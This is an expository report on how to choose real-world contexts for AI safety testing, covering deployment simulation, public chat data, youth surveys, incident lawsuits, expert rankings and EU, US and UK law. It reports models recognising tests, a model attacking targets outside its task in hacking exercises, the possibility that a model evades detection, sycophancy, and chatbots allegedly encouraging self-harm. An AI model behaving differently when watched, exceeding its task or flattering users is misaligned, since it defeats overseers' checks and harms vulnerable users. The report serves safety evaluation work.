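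Simulated coding work gives the model more signs that it is being tested. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, the model's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI repeated the comparison on only the tasks where neither model had shown awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This filtering helps, but it can't remove cases where a model noticed the test and didn't mention it in its reasoning. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter suggests that tool errors and unexpected file changes can trigger suspicion in real sessions too.

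The problem was bigger for Apollo Research, an outside safety lab that tested the same model. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% of Apollo's samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Because of this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

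Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises, and in some of them it attacked targets outside its task. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. The institute did not yet know how much this belief had influenced the model's actions.

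Artificial tests can also disagree with real use for other reasons. The August tests of ChatGPT's new default models included conversations about self-harm with simulated users who were deliberately difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90% of the time, down from 97% for the previous model. Experiments with real users showed no increase in bad replies, and OpenAI said it would look into the discrepancy. Both results could be correct, since the simulated users may behave differently from real ones.

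METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, writes in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that if a future model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR holds that ordinary testing before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Deployment simulation has the same problem, since many of its graders infer what the model intends from its reasoning.

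### Public conversations as a substitute for private logs

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's logs, but they can use the public WildChat collection. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected its million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting estimates of misbehaviour rates differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replaying WildChat conversations is useful for spotting common failures, but a poor basis for ranking two similar models.

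Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge honesty. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that without this reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, though the difference was not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty. The paper also found much larger errors for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, which WildChat hardly covers.

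The WildChat conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled had no more than two user messages. Relationship conversations in Anthropic's study of personal guidance averaged 22 turns. An evaluator studying companionship or emotional dependence would therefore find few suitable conversations in WildChat. People who volunteer their chats for publication probably also hold back the most sensitive ones.

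An outside evaluator can't complete the method's final step, because the real rates after release are also private. Williams and colleagues could measure the error in forecasts based on WildChat only because they had OpenAI's data. Nobody has published the same check for another company, and WildChat may work best for OpenAI's models because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to test public datasets against their private logs. Outsiders could then learn how far to trust the public datasets without developers releasing anyone's conversations.

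They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged whether each of 10,000 replies per model was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (rank correlation of 0.97).

That is far higher than the correlations between deception or manipulation tasks in earlier experiments, but it doesn't necessarily show that ordinary chats can stand in for dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall score may depend largely on everyday failures, such as making things up or complying too readily, which WildChat also detects. The two rankings could then agree closely even if neither shows which model is most likely to manipulate someone when the stakes are high.

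## Surveys, incident reports and expert judgement on contexts that usage records miss

Anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) and run it on a private computer, so the developer has no record of the conversations. When another company builds a product on a model, the developer may process every message without knowing who the customers are or what they did afterwards. Children who hide their age appear as adults in the developer's records.

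Children can get access to AI tools in several ways. The California School Boards Association's summary, *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, notes that minors can reach companion platforms intended for adults. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) notes that people can use some tools, including ChatGPT, without signing up. Blocking a tool may just move its use elsewhere. According to Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, 44% of teenage AI users have had a tool blocked or banned, and 59% of those switched to a personal device.

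### What young people tell surveys

Surveys can reach some of these users because they don't depend on usage logs. In March 2026, Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 and found that 67% had used an AI chatbot. Among 9- to 12-year-olds, who are below the usual minimum age of 13, the figure was 58%. Of all the children who used any kind of AI, 57% had asked it about their health or body and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

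*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. About 20% of young people in the United States, Canada and the UK used AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. A developer that recruits test participants only in English-speaking countries would therefore miss countries where daily use is more common among young people.

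Estimates of how many young people use AI in a particular way depend heavily on the sample and the question. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey by the Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, in which 90% of students had used a chatbot. According to the charity's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with it, so they may not be typical. On mental health, Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026) describes a survey led by RAND and other institutions, and the Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026) gives a figure from separate national research.

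| Source | People surveyed | Use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 | Ever used a chatbot | 67% |
| NPR | About 5,500 American students aged 9 to 17 | Ever used a chatbot | 90% |
| CSBA | Americans aged 13 to 17 | Ever interacted with an AI companion | 72% |
| Gault | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
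| Click2Houston | 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 | Sought mental health advice from a chatbot | 19% |
| The Jed Foundation | Young Americans reporting mental health struggles | Used generative AI for mental health support | 12% |

The last two rows seem reversed, since people who are struggling should be more likely to ask for help. But "advice" may cover a single question about sleep, while "support" suggests something more regular. The two companion figures also differ by more than a factor of two. Someone who tried a companion app once out of curiosity has interacted with a companion, but might not say they use AI as one.

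Surveys also count people, whereas usage records count conversations or messages. If a third of users devote 5% of their messages to their feelings and the rest never mention theirs, the topic accounts for about 1.7% of messages. A use that looks rare in a developer's records may therefore involve a large share of the developer's users. The formula for expected harm uses the share of conversations, so a tester can't put a survey figure directly into it. The number of people who ever enter a context may be more useful for bounding the worst case.

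In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. The charity found that students who turned to AI in distress reported worse mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Neither survey can show whether AI use contributes to distress or whether distressed people are more likely to use AI. The answer matters less for choosing tests than for policy, because either way a companion product's users will include more lonely people than a typical panel of test participants. A tester should therefore recruit lonely adults or at least imitate lonely users.

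Even anonymous surveys probably miss some sensitive use. Common Sense Media recruited children through their parents, who had to consent, and some children may have worried that a parent would see their answers. Children whose parents refuse consent may also use AI differently from those surveyed. A survey could ask about open-weight models, but users of a companion app often don't know whose model it runs on.

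### What interviews add

Neither surveys nor logs show how one person's uses of AI fit together. Researchers at Google and the consultancy Gemic studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025 for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Participants recorded videos about three recent experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Many went through their chat histories with the interviewer. In each city, four participants also brought a friend or relative, so the researchers could check people's accounts of themselves against someone else's.

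People whose lives were unpredictable, for example because of money trouble or the loss of friends and family, tended to use AI in more areas and more sensitive ones. One American woman with several jobs, a recent bereavement and few people to turn to called her chatbot her nutritionist, her adviser and her "big sister". A Singaporean teacher with a stable life and many friends used AI mainly for lesson plans and emails.

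A study that sorts conversations by topic might file the woman's questions under diet, relationships and employment, and find nothing unusual in any of them. Part of the risk is that she relies on one system for all three. A tester could simulate this by giving the model a long history with a single user and then asking for advice that conflicts with what a friend or doctor has said.

The interviews also give reason to doubt that users will leave a product that fails them. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly promised to finish a presentation for investors, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much with other things. A developer that looks for serious errors by watching for drops in use could miss errors like this one.

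Google funded the study, and most of its authors worked there or at the firm it had hired. The participants were unusually heavy users, so the 51 interviews can't show how common these patterns are. They are more useful for suggesting which features of a user's life to include in a test.

### Harms that appeared where tests were thin

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model excessively flattering. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before release the company had run tests of mathematics, coding and general chat, safety tests that included questions about suicide and health, and a trial with a small share of real users. The scores looked good and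 trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead.

The trial covered real contexts but missed the problem because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. Choosing the right contexts does not help much if harmful replies score well. OpenAI later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

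*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a context that differs from ordinary use mainly in length. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him over months of conversations. OpenAI denies responsibility. The GPT-4o checks had covered self-harm, but OpenAI said on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. A tester who had used only short conversations about self-harm would have missed the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for long conversations and said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

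A companion app had faced a similar lawsuit earlier. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, and his mother sued the company that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial examined what the company had tested for teenage users or whether the chatbot had caused the death. In 2025, Common Sense Media and researchers at Stanford posed as teenagers on several companion apps and concluded that the apps were too risky for anyone under 18. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors later that year.

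All three cases involve emotional conversations, but they don't prove that these are the most harmful context. They are among the best-known cases partly because the victims or their families had transcripts and because a teenager's death attracts journalists and lawyers.

### Why incident counts cannot give rates

The number of reports from a context is roughly the number of conversations there, multiplied by the harm rate and by the chance that someone reports each harm. Incident databases, which mostly collect news stories, contain only the number of reports. The invented example below shows how misleading that number can be.

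| | Companion app | Tax advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 1 million | 20 million |
| Harm rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance that someone reports a harm | 2% | 0.05% |
| Reports | 20 | 10 |

The companion app has twice as many reports as tax advice, although the two have the same harm rate and the app produces a twentieth as many harmful conversations. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly warns that its database of suspected side effects can't be used to determine how often a side effect occurs.

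The chance that a harm is reported depends on whether a person notices it, connects it with the model and is willing to tell someone. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for their age. Of those children, 33% had told a trusted adult the last time it happened and 53% had not. If one in 20 of those adults had then complained to the company, it would have heard about fewer than 2% of these experiences. Secrecy is also common in more serious matters. According to Click2Houston, nearly two-thirds of the young people who sought mental health advice from chatbots had told nobody that they used them.

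Manipulation is particularly easy to miss because victims may feel well advised when it succeeds, as the high ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest. A crude scam that fails may produce more complaints than a subtle one that works. Publicity can also increase reports while the harm rate stays the same or falls, since other families may recognise a similar pattern and come forward after a well-known lawsuit.

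A single well-documented incident can still show that a failure is possible and suggest how it happens. A developer can also check its list of contexts against past incidents by asking whether its current tests include the kind of user, product and length of conversation involved in each one. If they repeatedly don't, the list is probably missing other contexts too. Passing this check is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because a developer that adds a test after every lawsuit will cover all the known cases but may miss the next one.

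### Asking the people in a setting what to test

Context specification is a way to find problems before they cause an incident. Holmes and colleagues start with the people who will buy, use or oversee a system, or live with its decisions. Evaluators collect these people's concerns through interviews, workshops, surveys and documents. They then group the concerns into defined, measurable properties and describe how the system might cause each outcome. A language model can summarise the documents, but evaluators usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to staff.

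Their worked example is a publicly owned rail company with 1,000 employees. It wants an AI tool that ranks applicants for rail operations controller, a safety-critical job, and answers recruiters' questions about candidates through a chatbot. Managers might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, whether staff will lose skills by relying on it, and who will be liable for mistakes. The evaluators turn these questions into measures of productivity, over-reliance and accountability.

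The result is a short document called a Context Brief. In the rail example, it records that the tool's ranking may not reward the skills a controller needs during a disruption, and that a chatbot's summary may influence how recruiters see a candidate. It also lists what nobody knows yet, such as how often recruiters overrule the ranking, whether anyone records this, and whether recruiters read the summary before the application.

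These gaps determine which test to use. Evaluators can check a summary's accuracy on a computer, but they have to watch recruiters at work or run a realistic trial to find out whether a tired recruiter accepts the summary without reading the application. A developer testing the same model on a standard set of hiring questions would probably check only accuracy.

The rail company is hypothetical, so the example shows what the method produces but not whether it finds harms that other methods miss. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date. The people consulted may also have reasons to keep quiet, for instance if recruiters already ignore the official procedure.

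The method also starts from a deployment that someone has already chosen, so it can help the rail company decide what to test but can't help the model's developer decide whether to spend its budget on hiring, pensions or companionship. A developer could prepare briefs with customers in several industries and look for recurring worries, though this would still leave out private users of open-weight models and anyone whose product the developer doesn't know about.

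### How far experts agree on priorities

A developer can compare contexts by asking experts to rank them. In the invented example below, three experts rank four contexts from most important to test (1) to least important (4).

| Context | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companionship | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Health | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Finance | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
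| Politics | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

In the average ranking, companionship ties with health, although two experts ranked companionship first and the other ranked it last. The experts hardly agree, with rank correlations between pairs of 0.4, −0.2 and −0.8. Perhaps Expert C is thinking about how many people ask about health, while the others are thinking about how badly a lonely person could be hurt. Asking separately about usage share, harm rate and severity would show whether this is so. The developer could then take the usage shares from records and surveys, and use expert judgement mainly for the severity weights.

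Surveys of experts have often asked about broad scenarios rather than deployment contexts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 86% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI making false information easy to spread, and 79% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Several other scenarios each concerned more than 70% to the same degree. The researchers agreed fairly strongly that these problems are serious, but their answers give a tester little help in choosing between them. Requiring experts to divide a fixed budget among contexts would produce a clearer ranking.

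Experts agree much less about probabilities. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a median probability of 12% that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave about 2%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, did little to narrow the gap. Experts could consult experiments when judging a far less extreme harm, such as a bad pension recommendation, but the tournament is still a reason not to expect discussion alone to produce agreement.

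The Delphi method is meant to reduce the influence of loud or senior participants. Experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Their answers often converge, which may be because they learn something or because they don't want to stand out. Another approach is to give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. A developer could ask experts to predict the results of an experiment such as Akbulut and colleagues' before showing them the data. This can identify who is good at predicting efficacy, but a good forecaster has no special authority on whether losing £500 is worse than a week of distress.

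How a developer should combine the rankings depends on its aim. To estimate total harm, it can use the typical severity weights and check how much the result changes under each expert's own weights. To bound the worst case, it has reason to test any context that even one well-informed expert ranks first, especially if that expert works with the people concerned. In the example, the developer would then test both companionship and health, whatever their average ranks.

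## How sector-specific laws decide which uses are tested

Legislators also have to judge which uses of a model could do the most harm, and unlike a panel of experts, they can require the tests. Most laws that now apply to chatbots follow the pattern of product-safety law, in which the required testing depends on the purpose the maker declares.

### Testing for a declared purpose

If the maker of a home blood-pressure monitor declares that adults will use it on the upper arm, that largely determines whom to recruit for the tests, how accurate the readings must be and which mistakes to expect, such as a loose cuff. If another company later sells the monitor for newborns, it has changed the purpose, and the old results no longer cover the product.

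The EU's AI Act works in a similar way. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, is a marked-up copy of the Act as amended in July 2026. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market under its own name.

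Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release, against measures and thresholds that the providers set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Providers must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse and whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Article 10 requires test data to reflect the geographical, behavioural and functional setting of the intended use, so data from Ireland may not be enough to test a hiring tool meant for Poland.

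These rules largely determine which contexts to test, but only for a product with a definite purpose. If the developer of a general-purpose model declared one narrow purpose, the tests would miss most of what people do with the model, and testing for every purpose would never end. The Act therefore has separate rules for models and for the systems that companies build on them.

| Part of the AI Act | Testing it requires | Applies from |
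| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on harmful manipulation (Article 5) | None stated | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models (Articles 53 and 55) | Evaluation and adversarial testing of the most advanced models | 2 August 2025 |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images of real people without consent, and on child sexual abuse material | None stated, but safeguards must work | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Tests for the intended purpose | 2 December 2027 |
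| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same, plus the product's own safety assessment | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began in August 2026. Legislators postponed the two dates for high-risk systems in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards that providers of high-risk systems need.

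### The ban on manipulation

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if the technique aims to distort, or distorts, a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A similar ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

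The ban applies in every domain, so a developer can't avoid it by declaring a different purpose. But it doesn't require testing for manipulation or specify which contexts to test. A developer that wants to know whether its model complies has to choose those contexts itself.

Experiments like the one by Akbulut and colleagues measure parts of this definition. They can show only that a group's decisions changed, but a regulator may have to show that a particular customer would have decided differently. They also can't show whether the last condition would be met, because researchers avoid causing significant harm. The parallel ban's list of vulnerabilities does not mention loneliness, and it is unclear whether loneliness counts as a "social situation".

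### The high-risk list

A system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and elections. The table compares some listed uses with similar unlisted ones.

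| Listed in Annex III | Not listed |
| --- | --- |
| Influencing how people vote in an election or referendum | Persuading people to sign a petition about a policy |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Advising a person which fund to buy |
| Deciding which emergency patients to treat first | Recommending a sleep supplement |
| Screening job applicants | Advising someone whether to leave a job |
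| Marking students' work | Keeping a lonely student company |

The uses listed in Annex III are mostly decisions that an institution makes about a person, while the unlisted ones mostly involve a person seeking advice. A developer that tested only the listed uses would have skipped the investment task, where Gemini had its largest measured effect on beliefs, and the relationship conversations in which Claude was often sycophantic.

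For most uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, the provider checks its own compliance. The provider can also argue under Article 6 that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. It cannot make this argument if the system profiles people.

The Commission can add uses to the list without new legislation. Under Article 7, it must consider how widely people use a system, how severe and reversible the harm could be, and how vulnerable or dependent the affected people are. These criteria resemble usage share and severity. The Commission must also consider past harm or significant concerns about likely harm, so it doesn't have to wait for an injury. But it can add uses only within the eight existing areas. Companionship fits none of them well, so the Parliament and the Council would probably have to change the Act to add it.

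For general-purpose systems, a lot depends on guidance that the European Commission has not finished. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted it. Under this reading, a company that markets a chatbot for "any task at work" would have to test it for hiring or clearly exclude hiring everywhere it describes the product.

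The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. They would also have little effect on the uses in the right-hand column, because a broadly marketed chatbot would be treated as having only the high-risk uses that the law already recognises.

### Duties on the model and the Code of Practice

The developer of a general-purpose model has duties regardless of how its customers use the model. Article 53 requires the developer to produce technical documentation, including test results, and to give other companies enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits. Kalkar and colleagues found that these companies rarely get the information they need for a proper test, so this duty to share information could help if the Commission enforces it well.

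Article 55 of the EU AI Act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) describes one way to comply. Developers can choose not to sign it, but they must still meet the duties in Article 55.

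According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI (2025) explains that signatories must also write scenarios of how each risk could arise in the real world. According to the law firm BCLP, they report the results to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

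The Code gives developers their clearest legal reason to test for manipulation, but it doesn't specify whether to test in finance or romance, in Hindi or English. It defines the risk as strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. An election campaign fits this definition more easily than a companion app that persuades one lonely user to stay online, although the app's behaviour might qualify if repeated across millions of users. A developer could therefore satisfy the Code with good tests of political persuasion and leave companionship untested.

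### When a health chatbot becomes a medical device

American and British agencies were still revising some of their rules in 2026, so dates matter here. In both countries, medical-device law depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do.

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some tools for health professionals if the professional can review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely on the software. The exemption doesn't cover tools that advise patients. If a product needs authorisation, its maker tests it for the stated use and patients, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance for professional tools, including some that give only one recommendation.

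In 2023, the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, said that a language model is likely to be a medical device if its developer directs it towards medical purposes, but unlikely to be one if it is for general use with no medical claims. The maker of a medical device must produce evidence for the device's intended purpose, and for higher-risk classes an outside body checks that evidence. In England, health-service standards also require the hospital or clinic to assess the clinical risks of a new digital system in its own setting.

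The intended purpose can be hard to determine. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to let people connect their medical records and ask about them, while stating that it was not for diagnosis or treatment. Someone who uploads blood test results may well treat the answer as a diagnosis anyway.

### Finance: rules for firms and rules for advice

Financial rules apply mainly to firms. SR 11-7, guidance that American bank regulators issued in 2011, set the pattern for managing the risk of a faulty model. The regulators told banks to have people independent of a model's developers check its design, monitor its performance and compare its outputs with real outcomes. They also expected banks to validate their own use of models bought from suppliers. The guidance was about quantitative estimates such as credit losses, so it fits poorly with a chatbot's conversations. The Bank of England's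 similar principles for larger banks took effect in May 2024.

These rules put the test in the right setting, with the bank's own customers and products. But they mainly protect the bank from relying on wrong outputs, so a chatbot that is very effective at selling unsuitable funds might pass.

Rules on advice relate more closely to manipulation. In the United States, investment advisers owe clients a duty of loyalty and care, and brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. In Britain, a firm generally needs authorisation to give personal investment advice. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to support good outcomes for retail customers and, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand what firms tell them.

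If the accountant from the first section's example uses a broker's app to ask about the share fund, the broker is responsible for how the chatbot communicates and should have evidence that customers understand it. If the accountant asks the same model in a plain chat window, there may be no authorised firm, and the Consumer Duty doesn't apply to a developer that the authority doesn't regulate. The developer might be giving advice without authorisation, but that is a licensing dispute and doesn't produce test results.

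### Companion and therapy chatbots

California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 after several teenagers' deaths, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, with exceptions such as customer-service bots and some video-game characters. Because the definition depends on what the chatbot can do, it could include a general chatbot that its maker never sold as a companion.

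The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled. It must also have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals to the state each year. People injured by a violation can already sue.

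SB 243 does not require a test before release. An operator's protocol could work in short exchanges and fail after weeks of conversation, a weakness OpenAI acknowledged in its own safeguards. The annual count of referrals leaves out the cases the chatbot missed, so it won't reveal this failure.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots encourages testing by offering suppliers a defence against some legal claims if they follow a written policy that includes testing before release and regularly afterwards. The tests must check that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist. That comparison is demanding and sensible, but it applies only to chatbots that present themselves as therapy or that a reasonable person would take for it. Illinois's 2025 law instead bans companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, so a compliant company has no such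 product to test there.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission used its general powers to order seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children.

In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services and services where users share content with one another, so it leaves out some one-to-one chatbots. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all one-to-one chatbots. Those duties would still not cover most emotional manipulation, because it is usually legal.

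### What the pending federal bills would change

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article that month in the publication Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
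- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

These proposals would mainly change who tests a model. A government evaluator could choose contexts that the developer would rather avoid, but might well concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's rules on AI companions would probably stay in force. The boundaries of medical-device and investment law also seem likely to stay the same.

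### One dosage question in three products

Suppose a 70-year-old who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a model how much paracetamol is safe to take every day. The model gives the same answer in a general chatbot, a hospital tool and a companion app.

| Product | Main rules | Who must test the dosage answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbot | EU duties on the model; medical-device law only if the maker intends a medical use | Probably nobody |
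| Hospital tool | Medical-device law, with a possible exemption in the US | The tool's maker, usually with an outside check in the EU |
| Companion app | California's SB 243 and similar state laws; the EU ban on manipulation | Probably nobody |

In the EU, the developer of a general chatbot must evaluate the model for systemic risks if it is advanced enough, but the Code's four named risks don't include a wrong paracetamol dose. The chatbot isn't a medical device if its maker intends no medical use. It doesn't become high-risk through the product-safety route either, because the AI Act doesn't extend product laws to new products, according to the European Commission's draft guidelines. The American and British positions are similar.

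On 31 August 2026, the EU also added ChatGPT to the services that face stricter rules under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms and search engines. *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to comply and must assess risks that include harm to users' well-being. But *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information, not its conversation. An answer based on a web search might therefore fall under these rules when the same answer from the model's memory does not.

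A company connects the model to patients' records and sells it to hospitals for checking doses. In a 2017 case involving Philips, the EU's Court of Justice held that software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The company must therefore show that the tool works for the patients and staff the company says it is for, and a certified outside body will normally check the evidence. From August 2028, the tool must also meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

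The company that builds the tool has these duties, not the model's developer. If a hospital instead gave a general chatbot this medical purpose, Article 25 could make the hospital the provider. In the US, the tool might escape FDA review if a pharmacist can check the reasons for each answer. An English hospital would have to assess the clinical risks on its own wards.

In a companion app, the user asks about a painkiller dose in a chat with a character they have talked to every night for months. SB 243 requires a protocol for self-harm, which could help if the user is considering an overdose but is irrelevant if they only have a sore knee. The EU's ban on manipulation doesn't cover an honest mistake, and the app is not a medical device unless its maker gives it a medical purpose.

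The law thus requires testing the answer only where a professional is likely to read it first. Strict rules make sense for hospitals, because patients are often frailer and staff may act on the tool's answers many times a day. But the companion app's user may have nobody to catch a mistake, and months of friendly conversation may have made them more inclined to trust the app.

### The case for sector rules

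Sector regulators have knowledge and access to records that a model developer lacks. A medicines regulator knows which dosing errors kill people and how to design a trial to detect them. A financial regulator can demand a firm's complaints and sales records, which show what customers did after talking to the model.

Sector rules also make some severity judgements public. Few outsiders can see or challenge a developer's decision that a harmful conversation about health is ten times as bad as one about coding. A legislature may be wrong to cover credit scoring but not investment advice, but voters and companies can see that choice and argue about it.

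Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time. If the Act does overregulate, adding more uses to the list of high-risk uses could discourage useful products without necessarily improving the tests that the remaining companies run.

Legislators have moved some AI rules into sector-specific laws. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendments, explains that AI in machinery will follow the machinery regulation, which the Commission must update with the AI Act's high-risk requirements. This should reduce duplicate testing of factory robots, but it can't help with products that belong to no sector.

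### The case for duties on the model

Lawmakers often write sector rules after harm has occurred. California passed its companion chatbot law after teenagers had died, and the EU banned AI "nudification" systems after they had spread widely. Article 7 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to act on likely harm, but the Commission will rarely prioritize a use that nobody has complained about.

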